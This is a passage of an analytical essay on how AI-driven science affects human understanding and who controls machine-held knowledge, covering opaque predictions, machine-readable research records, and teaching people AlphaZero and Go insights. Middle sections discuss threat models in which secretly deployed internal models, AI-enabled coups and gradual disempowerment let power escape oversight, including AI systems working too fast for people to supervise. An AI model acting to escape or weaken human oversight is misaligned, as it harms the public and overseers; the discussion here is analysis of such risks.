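Anaesthetics and metformin are a good precedent, but it applies to fewer AI results than it seems to. Those drugs became accepted because doctors gave them to patients and observed the results. Many AI results are predictions from existing records, and a prediction can be accurate but dangerous to act on. Researchers once used a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. The network was generally more accurate than models built by hand, but it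 rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had excellent survival rates because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them.

Anyone who knew how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma could see the mistake. A trial that sent some of these patients home would also have exposed it, but only by seriously harming some of them. The history of medicine therefore supports using unexplained treatments that have passed trials much more than it supports acting on an unexplained prediction just because similar predictions have come true.

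### A world too detailed to understand

A bolder argument is that the world may be too complex for people to always understand. Weinberger (2019), in *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, says that machine learning, like other recent tools, shows people how intricate the everyday world is, and that to benefit from it they must stop insisting on always understanding that world. He made this case earlier in a 2017 essay, which Clark (2017) quotes at length in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*. Scientists have always simplified their models so that people could hold them in their heads, but computers can now build models as big as the subject requires. The way these models justify their conclusions is alien to people, but Weinberger thinks the machines "may be closer to the truth than we humans ever could be".

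One of his examples is a 200-acre replica of the Mississippi basin that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1940s. The engineers predicted floods by running water through it. This worked well, and nobody had to calculate the flow from a theory of the river. But the engineers did have to decide what to include. They exaggerated the height of the land and left out the crops, and he accepts that the replica would probably have been no use for studying algae. Somebody still had to understand what the replica left out, and people who use a neural network often lack that knowledge, as the pneumonia case shows.

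He is probably right that some subjects have no short explanation, but the size of a model does not show which ones. The network that picked out a candidate drug for gonorrhoea was opaque, yet researchers found a simple reason why the molecule works. His argument is a reasonable excuse to stop looking for an explanation only after people have looked hard and failed to find one.

He also accepts that society may refuse to use some of what machines find. Clark takes up his example of credit scoring, where US law forbids lenders to act on certain correlations, such as those with race, even if they are accurate, and requires them to give reasons when they turn someone down. Even a writer this relaxed about opacity evidently doesn't think reliability is enough in such cases.

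### Explanations on request

Perhaps nobody needs to store explanations in advance, because an AI can supply one when someone asks. *The next unit of science* (Requarth, 2026) describes a version of this idea from Michael Eisen, a computational biologist and former editor of the journal *eLife*. Eisen predicted in 2023 that scientists would stop publishing one fixed narrative for everybody, and that readers would instead query the underlying experiments and data to get a "paper on demand" suited to what they wanted to know. If failures at the enzyme laboratory suddenly rose again, its staff could ask the agent about the temperature order. Since most findings never cause trouble, explaining them only on request would save a great deal of effort.

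Requesting an explanation when one is needed works for a finding that someone already doubts or wants to extend. But people have to notice that they need an explanation, and often they notice only because they already understand the subject. No one would have questioned the asthma prediction without knowing something about asthma. Jeannot lists other things scientists do with theories they understand, including finding errors and forming new hypotheses by analogy. These depend on having the theory in mind before any question arises. A chemist may think of an analogy while working on another problem, but she would not know to request an explanation of a theory she had no reason to think relevant.

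### Unexplained answers that interact

In 2019 Zittrain compared machine learning's answers to those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, "except they appear to be consistently right". Part of his worry about intellectual debt is that one system's output becomes another's input, often without anyone deciding to connect them, and the combination does things nobody foresaw.

He illustrates this with a book about the genetics of flies, which one Amazon seller was offering in 2011 for just over $1.7 million. Seller A set its price each day at 99.83% of Seller B's, to be slightly cheaper. Seller B, who probably had no copy and planned to buy one from A if an order came in, set its price at 127.059% of A's. Each round therefore multiplied the price:

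0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Neither rule involved AI, and both were easy to understand. This weakens the claim that the danger comes from unexplained answers, because people also fail to foresee how simple rules will interact. But the rules' simplicity let Eisen, the same biologist who predicted the paper on demand, diagnose the problem quickly by working out both formulas from a few days of prices. He would have had much less information to work with if the prices had come from two opaque models.

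Someone who cares only about reliability can answer that people should test the combinations too, but ten systems have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, so nobody will test them all. Knowing how things work lets people rule out most combinations or pick the ones to worry about. For example, a pharmacist watches for drugs that the liver breaks down with the same enzyme and does not need a trial of every pair. Zittrain's argument therefore succeeds in medicine and finance, where unexplained answers constantly interact, but it has little force against a protein prediction that a laboratory will test before using it for anything else.

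### Whether AI systems can belong to the scientific community

Science has continued despite earlier losses of understanding. Few researchers do by hand what their statistical software does, and few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whom anyone could still consult. Even the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people had designed. But AI can take over a task without any person acquiring the understanding it displaces, and it can also take over the checking.

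This reply succeeds because the earlier losses of understanding did not affect everybody at once, so they are no precedent for a loss that would. It does not establish how much harm such a loss would do, which depends on whether people would ever need that understanding again.

A defender might say that the understanding has not been lost, because the AI systems that hold it are new members of the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out membership. Communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and they have changed those decisions before. At present, AI systems do not answer to professional norms or stake a reputation on their claims. Their developers can be held to account, but a journal cannot sanction a model as it would a fraudulent author. If future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to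 refuse them membership.

They add that admitting AI would not advance human understanding. This can seem circular, because human understanding is the aim they are defending, but they argue that it matters because it lets a society contest and direct what it does, which is possible only if people have that understanding. This will not persuade someone who cares only about reliable results, but such a person also has no need to make AI a member of anything.

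*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) offers a way to separate the two questions. It sets out three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from established scientific principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, arguing that scientific knowledge belongs to the collective enterprise and need not exist in any individual. This is close to Hardwig's idea of the community as knower. One can accept this view and still think that people do not understand why a given protein folds as it does. If an AI member of the community could explain the reason well enough for people to follow and test it, people would understand the finding, and the AI's membership would no longer matter to the question of understanding.

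### Living as interpreters

In a one-page story for the journal *Nature*, Chiang (2000) pictured a society that has accepted all this. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. "Metahumans", people with genetically enhanced brains, now do the research. They share it by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use, and their translations baffle even the most brilliant humans. Some human scientists have left the field, and others have turned to hermeneutics, the art of interpretation. They decipher metahuman publications and take devices apart to learn the physics behind them. They also try to work out what a giant collider under the Gobi Desert is doing by detecting its neutrinos with a metahuman device they do not understand.

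4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) called this picture "oddly familiar". Interpretation can be real science. The chemists who worked out how an AI-selected molecule kills gonorrhoea were doing something like it, and their work was worth doing.

Life in the story is tolerable partly because the metahumans publish their work, share their devices and do not compete with humans for anything. Being good at science does not guarantee any of that. The editorial's best argument for human research is that metahumans are so far ahead that they overlook human concerns. For example, they might never think to look for a therapy that would let ordinary people gradually upgrade their own minds. This is also a good argument for letting people choose some of the questions, as Heidari and Mohseni's test requires, even if someone else is better at answering them.

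### Research recorded for machines first

Some researchers want to stop treating people as the main readers of research. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a format called the Agent-Native Research Artifact, "designed not to be read, but to be operated".

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary papers leave out most of what the researchers learned. Papers tell a tidy story and omit the failed experiments, so other groups repeat them. Liu and colleagues call this the storytelling tax. In 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of research-engineering tasks, they found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Better records could save only part of that, since many runs would have failed anyway. The engineering tax is the loss of practical details that reviewers can do without but that anyone repeating the work needs. Of the 8,921 requirements that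 experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%.

The new format is a folder of text files and code in four layers:

| Layer | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Scientific logic | The problem, the claims, what would refute each claim, and which experiments support it |
| Code | The working programs, with their settings and the reasons for them |
| Exploration graph | A branching record of questions, decisions, dead ends and changes of direction |
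| Evidence | The raw results behind every claim |

At the end of each working session, a program goes through the researcher's conversation with the AI and files what matters in the folder. It labels each item as coming from the person or the AI, and an AI's suggestion stays a suggestion until the researcher confirms it.

Liu and colleagues compared agents using these folders with agents using the original paper and its code. The folders raised agents' accuracy in answering questions about the research from 72.4% to 93.7%, removing more than three quarters of the wrong answers. They raised the success rate in reproducing the work from 57.4% to 64.4%, removing only about a sixth of the failures. Better records evidently help agents find out what researchers did far more than they help agents repeat it. When the agents tried to improve on earlier work, the records of failure sped them up but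 could also keep a capable agent from trying new approaches.

The format could either reduce machine-held knowledge or add to it. It preserves things that human institutions used to lose. It would have recorded the enzyme agent's method as a rule of thumb, along with the rationale and limits it requires for every such rule. A person could read the file, but it would be much longer than a paper and written in clipped text, without the connecting prose that helps people follow an argument. Liu and colleagues would have machines check a submission's structure, reasoning and reproducibility, and leave human reviewers to judge its significance, novelty and taste. But a reviewer probably could not judge the significance of an argument she had not worked through.

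Requarth describes a project that keeps the paper but adds a machine-readable record. OpenEval, from Lior Pachter's group at Caltech, split about 16,000 *eLife* papers into nearly 2 million claims and had an AI evaluate each one. The AI agreed with human reviewers 81% of the time and covered 93% of the claims in a paper, while the reviewers covered 68%. It also connected two papers that did not cite each other, about how connections between brain cells weaken in different circuits. Together, the papers suggest that the mechanism varies by circuit. Jeannot fears that opaque theories will leave scientists less able to connect findings across disciplines, but in this case software found a connection that people had missed and could readily understand.

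Parkinson (2026), in *Writing science that humans and machines can read*, proposes that scientists keep writing papers for people but attach a structured summary for machines, which an AI drafts and the authors correct. The authors need to check the summary because, in her project on pesticides and bees, the language models did not reliably distinguish the species a study had tested from those it only mentioned.

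Her plan would not preserve the dead ends, but a journal could also ask for an exploration graph. The plan does keep the work of writing, which Requarth values because scientists often discover gaps in their reasoning while trying to explain a result. That work will be hard to protect, because PaperOrchestra, a Google system, turns raw laboratory notes into a manuscript ready for submission in about 40 minutes.

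## The view that the danger lies in who controls the knowledge

The enzyme agent's notes are stored on the laboratory's own computer, where staff could open them at any time, so someone who worries mainly about control would see little wrong. But suppose the company supplying the agent collects such notes from a thousand laboratories and trains its next model on them. The model designs enzymes that nobody else can make, and the company stops renting out the agent and sells the enzymes itself. Even if the company's chemists understand every step, the laboratories have lost their business to a rival whose methods they cannot see, and they cannot tell how far ahead it is.

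On this view, the main concern is therefore that knowledge is withheld. Understanding matters less, partly because people can gain power from knowledge they don't understand. For example, a company could exploit a flaw that its model had found in a bank's software even if none of its engineers understood how the attack worked.

### How a hidden lead could grow

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. It examines internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own company. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The report warns that power could build up through such use without anyone outside the company noticing.

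A company could use each secret discovery to reach the next one faster. An internal model discovers something valuable, such as a cheaper way to train models or a flaw in widely used software. The company keeps the discovery secret and uses it to build a better model, improve a product or protect its own systems. The better model makes the next discovery sooner. Each round also gives the company more reason for secrecy because, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out, it has little to gain from giving competitors the tools that speed up its own research.

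Suppose two companies progress at the same rate and one is three months ahead. Its internal model then doubles the speed of its research, while the rival has only weaker models and its research speeds up by half. Over the next six months, the leader makes twelve months of progress at the old rate and the rival makes nine, so the lead grows from three months to six. If both companies' research had doubled in speed, the lead would have stayed at three. The loop therefore widens a lead only if the leader's models speed up research by more than its rivals' models do.

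Outsiders would struggle to find out whether this was happening. A company that makes discoveries with human researchers has to hire them, and they publish papers, change jobs and talk. If it uses a model instead, it mostly needs chips and electricity, and nobody outside can tell what it is using the chips for. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that developers' safety policies and much outside testing concentrate on the period before public release, although a model can matter well before then. In a briefing reported in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how companies use those models.

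Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research took this concern to a general audience in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025). They describe companies' internal and often private AI development as a serious threat to society.

Parts of the loop already exist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes one week in September 2026 in which OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" and then revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. So internal models make important discoveries, and at least one company wants them to help build their successors. There is much less evidence that they have lengthened any company's lead. Because a longer lead would be hard to show from outside, the lack of evidence is a poor reason for either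 alarm or comfort.

### Exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought apply a similar argument to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. AI systems that could plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer networks could do much of that work instead. If many groups had such systems, a plotter's opponents could use them to detect and resist the plot. With exclusive access, a few executives or officials would have abilities that nobody else could match and others might not know existed.

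One project might get so far ahead by automating its research that no other project could resist it. But even without a large lead over rival companies, a project's leaders might be the only people who could use its strongest model without restrictions. Legislators, courts and journalists would have only the released version.

Machine-held knowledge would make such a plan easier to hide. A human team that found a hundred flaws in a country's military networks would include people who knew what they had found and could report it. If a model found the flaws and listed them in a file that only two people could open, far fewer people could report them. The argument is speculative, since nobody has taken over a country this way and AI systems can't yet replace most of an army. But it assumes only a few people with bad intentions, so good behaviour by most of the staff would not refute it.

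### Institutions that need what people know

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

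For example, a government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that the soldiers may refuse. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the security forces, both reasons to treat people well would weaken, even if elections continued as before.

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states are under less pressure to respond to their people. The precedent is suggestive but does not show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter a great deal.

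Kulveit and colleagues say a similar argument could apply to research, though they do not develop it. A chemist who understands a valuable process can take her expertise to a rival, teach students, give evidence in court or warn a regulator. Her employer therefore has to treat her well enough that she stays, and cannot safely do things that would horrify her. If the process exists only in a model, the employer escapes most of these constraints. The concern about control is closer to Heidari and Mohseni's than it first appears, because spreading understanding among many people also divides power, by making it harder for any single employer to monopolise the knowledge.

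The people who own the models may not keep control either. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, which would shift much of the power to the systems themselves. An executive who owned a large store of knowledge but relied on AI to tell him what was in it would have less control over it than his position suggested.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides into catastrophe with little opposition. He argues that people interpret new technologies, organise for or against them and sometimes reverse a trend, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This is a good objection to treating permanent disempowerment as the likely result of current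 trends. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate it, arguing that people would try to resist through governments and culture, but that companies enriched by AI would have growing influence over both.

Resistance also depends on people knowing what to resist. Campaigners against smoking could draw on evidence from doctors who did not work for tobacco companies. If the best evidence about a product were inside its maker's internal model, campaigners might have no independent experts to turn to. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing for harms that people can see, such as lost jobs, than for a lead that a company keeps secret.

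### Models that companies are afraid to release

Until recently, the obvious motive for keeping a model internal was commercial, but by late 2026 fear of unsafe release had become another. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and others were debating whether to train new ones at all.

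The sources are anonymous, and employees' fears do not measure what a model can do. The gap itself is easier to confirm because some of the results are public. For example, Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

A cautious company can therefore end up with the same exclusive access as a greedy one. Its position is also easier to defend, because critics would have to explain why the public would be safer if everybody had the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is right, because a company can misuse its own model or lose control of it, but it is still unclear who else should be able to use the model.

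Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He opposes a complete pause partly because he is concerned about who controls the technology and does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

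The embedded evaluators would let some outsiders see a company's lead, and a speed limit would slow the loop that might widen it. Anthropic's voluntary steps have a more mixed effect. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which slows the loop a little. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into greater capabilities. If the pause on release lasts longer than 14 days, Anthropic's researchers will be using models the public can't use. The pause may well be the safer choice, but it widens the gap that worries people who focus on control.

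### Rivals, open models and falling costs

Nobody has kept a long lead so far, which is the best reason to doubt that anyone will monopolise machine-held knowledge. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause, but he also considers the US lead over China far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

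Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group, found in its review of 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Once people have copies of such a model, the company that released it can't withdraw it, so its abilities are hard to monopolise again.

Costs are falling as well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $6,000 in two. The rate varies widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark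 to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even at 3-fold a year, a university could soon afford an ability that is expensive today.

This evidence makes a lasting monopoly on any fixed ability unlikely. It is less reassuring about internal models, because the comparisons and prices come from models that people outside the company can use. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a model that runs on home computers matches it a year after release, the company has an 18-month head start over home users. Nobody can calculate the head start for a model that the company never releases.

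Even a short lead can also bring lasting advantages. A company that is six months ahead could file patents, sign long contracts or copy data from a vulnerable network, and none of this would be undone when its rivals caught up. The frontier also keeps moving and getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Only a few companies can pay to develop the newest abilities, even though falling costs later make them available to many people.

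Even a rival with an equally good model may not find the same things, because it may never ask the same question. In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack came from an internal model, and it is uncertain how soon others would have found it. So rivals and falling prices are a good check on general ability but a weaker one on particular secrets.

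### Wider access to dangerous knowledge

Letting more people use the strongest models could make control of the knowledge less concentrated, but some of the knowledge in those models could help people do great harm. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes leading companies restricting access to models such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos because of risks in biology and cybersecurity. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists both dangers among its catastrophic risks, since weak actors could cause destructive chaos and strong ones could concentrate power.

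Suppose that each group with access to a dangerous method has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing or leaking it, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5%. With 5,000 groups, it is over 99%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows why a policy of trusting almost everyone fails when a single misuse or leak would be catastrophic.

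Secrecy does not remove the danger, because internal models are attractive targets for theft. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If a thief steals a dangerous method that a company has kept to itself, defenders will have had no time to prepare.

How far to widen access therefore depends on what the knowledge is. A software maker that is told about a flaw can publish a fix, and the flaw loses most of its use to attackers as people install the fix. A recipe for a dangerous virus may stay dangerous for decades, because nobody can patch the human body as they can software. Publishing the enzyme laboratory's temperature order would hurt no one. Companies have a good safety case for withholding the recipe, a temporary one for withholding the flaw, and only a commercial case for withholding the temperature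 order. An outsider who hears only that a model is "too dangerous to release" cannot tell how much of the model's knowledge falls into each group.

### Who should get access

People can check a company's lead without giving everyone its abilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends ways for companies to govern their internal use of AI, including rules on who may use a model and for what. Such rules would make it harder for one executive to exploit a model secretly. They would not restrain a company whose leaders agreed to exploit it together, so outsiders also need some view of how the company uses its models.

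AI Frontiers calls for the US government to require more information about developers' most capable internal systems. Officials could learn from these disclosures that a developer has a lead, but they may also want to use that lead themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in April on plans for US departments, including the State Department, to begin using a version of Mythos. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument applies to a head of state as much as to a chief executive, so reporting only to the government in power would shift part of the danger to that government. Legislators, courts and independent evaluators should be able to see at least a summary of what developers report.

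AI Frontiers also suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar. This is probably the best remedy for software, because defenders benefit first and the danger shrinks as they fix flaws. But the AI company still chooses which defenders get help. A hospital in a poor country may need the warning as badly as a large bank does, but is less likely to get it.

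Access for academics would do more to spread knowledge. If university chemists could question an internal model about enzymes, they could publish some of its knowledge, teach it and take it to other employers. Mills describes a proposal in which companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outside access through products for science, mathematics and other fields. That would spread useful results, but the company could end the access, monitor the questions and decide which version of the model researchers used. A scientist who depended on the company for access would be poorly placed to criticise it. The arrangement would be much better if an independent body chose the researchers, if they could use the same model as the company's staff, and if the company could delay publication only for a stated safety reason and a fixed time.

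People could use publicly governed models without a company's permission. Bengio wants the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good, and Fortune reports that he also favours international coordination and a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. A regulator can block dangerous uses, but it doesn't give the public a model of its own. Switzerland has gone some way towards a public model with Apertus, an open model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025.

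Staying at the frontier would be far more expensive. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter is larger than the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation, which is about $9 billion. A group of governments could afford that, but they would have to agree on who controlled the model, and a government that dominated the group could gain exclusive access. A public model a year behind the frontier is a more realistic aim. It would not include what the leading companies had discovered since, and it could not match them in an emergency, but it would give universities, courts and regulators a capable system that no company could take away. More of them could afford to run it if costs fell faster.

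## Can people learn what a trained model knows?

A university that runs its own copy of a model can query it freely, but it cannot look up the skills spread across the weights. If the enzyme agent had learned its temperature order in training and never written it down, the laboratory's staff would have had no file to read. They could have watched the agent and tried to copy it, or searched for the skill in the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried both, mostly on board games, where skill is easy to measure and long records show what people already knew.

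### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The most direct attempt to teach people what a model knows used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in the activity of its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts the program had learned that people didn't know, then tried to teach them to people.

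They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and they assume the network represents it as a direction in its activity. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept's direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

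To find such lists, Schut and colleagues used the program's habit of searching ahead. In any position AlphaZero considers many sequences of moves and prefers one. They compared the preferred sequence with others that the search had rated lower, and looked for a concept *v* that scored at least as high on the preferred sequence at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This leaves most entries at zero and keeps out irrelevant information.

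A direction that fits the data might still not affect the program's choices. Schut and colleagues tested this with strategic concepts that people had already labelled. When they pushed the network's activity slightly towards one of these concepts, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that required it, so the direction evidently did affect its choices.

Most of the candidate concepts were not useful for teaching. Players already knew some of them, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that the program learned late. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. They dropped any concept whose examples did not help this version with new positions,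 which removed 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It compared how accurately each concept could be reproduced from two sets of activity patterns, one from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's own games and the other from the same number of positions in human games. A concept passed only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games were always more accurate. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests.

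The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of them among the world's best players. Each first tried to solve puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, give the scores without saying which player earned which:

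| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four players improved, and at least some of the improvement looks like understanding. In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop on a square where Black would naturally chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king and makes it worth giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster missed the idea at first, but after seeing AlphaZero's line, called it clever and could explain what was wrong with the pawn's new position. On new puzzles for that concept, the player's score rose from zero to two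 out of four.

Another concept, which involved valuing space on the board over captured pieces, did not transfer. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but chose a different one afterwards. With four puzzles per concept, a decline like this could easily be due to chance, and so could an improvement.

The larger weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked that examples of the concept worked better than random positions from the program's games. They did not do the same with people, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up, getting used to AlphaZero's general style, or easier puzzles in the final round. The preprint describes the results as showing an improvement, while the journal version uses the more accurate word "suggest".

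Schut and colleagues also taught with hardly any words. They used examples because, they say, these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. Chess coaches often teach this way too, and it fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. But the players may have gained a better feel for certain positions without learning a principle they could write down and defend. An institution could pass on that feel only in the way it passes on other tacit skills.

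### Go players after AlphaGo

A study with four people and about a hundred test puzzles can show only that such learning is possible. There is much more evidence from professional Go players, who have had years to learn from superhuman programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply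 after 2016 and 2017.

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too, although nobody could have copied them from the best line. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contains, so players have no memorised answer to use. Players also gave better replies just after an opponent had departed from the best line, where a memorised sequence would end.

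Players also became more willing to try original moves, and those moves got better. Before the superhuman programs, an original move scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than a familiar one, but afterwards the gap was only about 0.09. So professionals seem to have learned something general enough to guide moves of their own.

The study is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of professionals who never heard about AI. The moves were also judged by a program, KataGo. It is stronger than any human judge, but players who came to prefer the same moves as the programs would score better partly for that reason. The study did not measure whether players could explain their improved choices. Because professionals could still go back to the programs, the Go data cannot show whether people would keep the skill, and pass it on, without them.

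### Passing a discovery down a chain of people

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested that directly. They recruited 1,155 people online and gave them a simple game. A player makes ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link adds or subtracts points. The natural approach is to avoid losses and take the links worth 200, for a total of up to 2,000. A better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 at the start, which opens up links worth 400:

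3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People dislike losses, so they rarely discovered this. A small learning program, which could practise on 1,000 networks, found it in about five minutes.

Brinkmann and colleagues then set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were copies of the program. Everyone else was human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and tried the same network themselves. Then they recorded games on new networks for the next generation. Because no player saw the same network twice, players had to learn the strategy rather than a particular solution.

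In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In each of the 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of these populations kept it to the end, and the other six lost it. About 30% to 50% of the people in each generation also described it in writing, although they knew nobody after them would read the description. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

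People can therefore preserve a machine's discovery without the machine for at least a few generations, though with substantial losses. All 15 populations had the strategy in the first generation that learned from the machines, but only nine still had it three handovers later. If the risk of loss were the same each time, about one in six of the populations that still had the strategy would lose it at every handover, and fewer than one in five of the original populations would have it after ten. The average lead of populations that started with machines over all-human ones also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last.

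In a group as small as eight, a strategy can vanish because the few people who have mastered it happen to play badly or nobody picks them as a teacher. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger groups were better at retaining complex discoveries. Participants in the Brinkmann study also could not talk to one another, and explicit teaching helps most when a strategy is complicated. A profession with textbooks and thousands of members should do better than these chains did.

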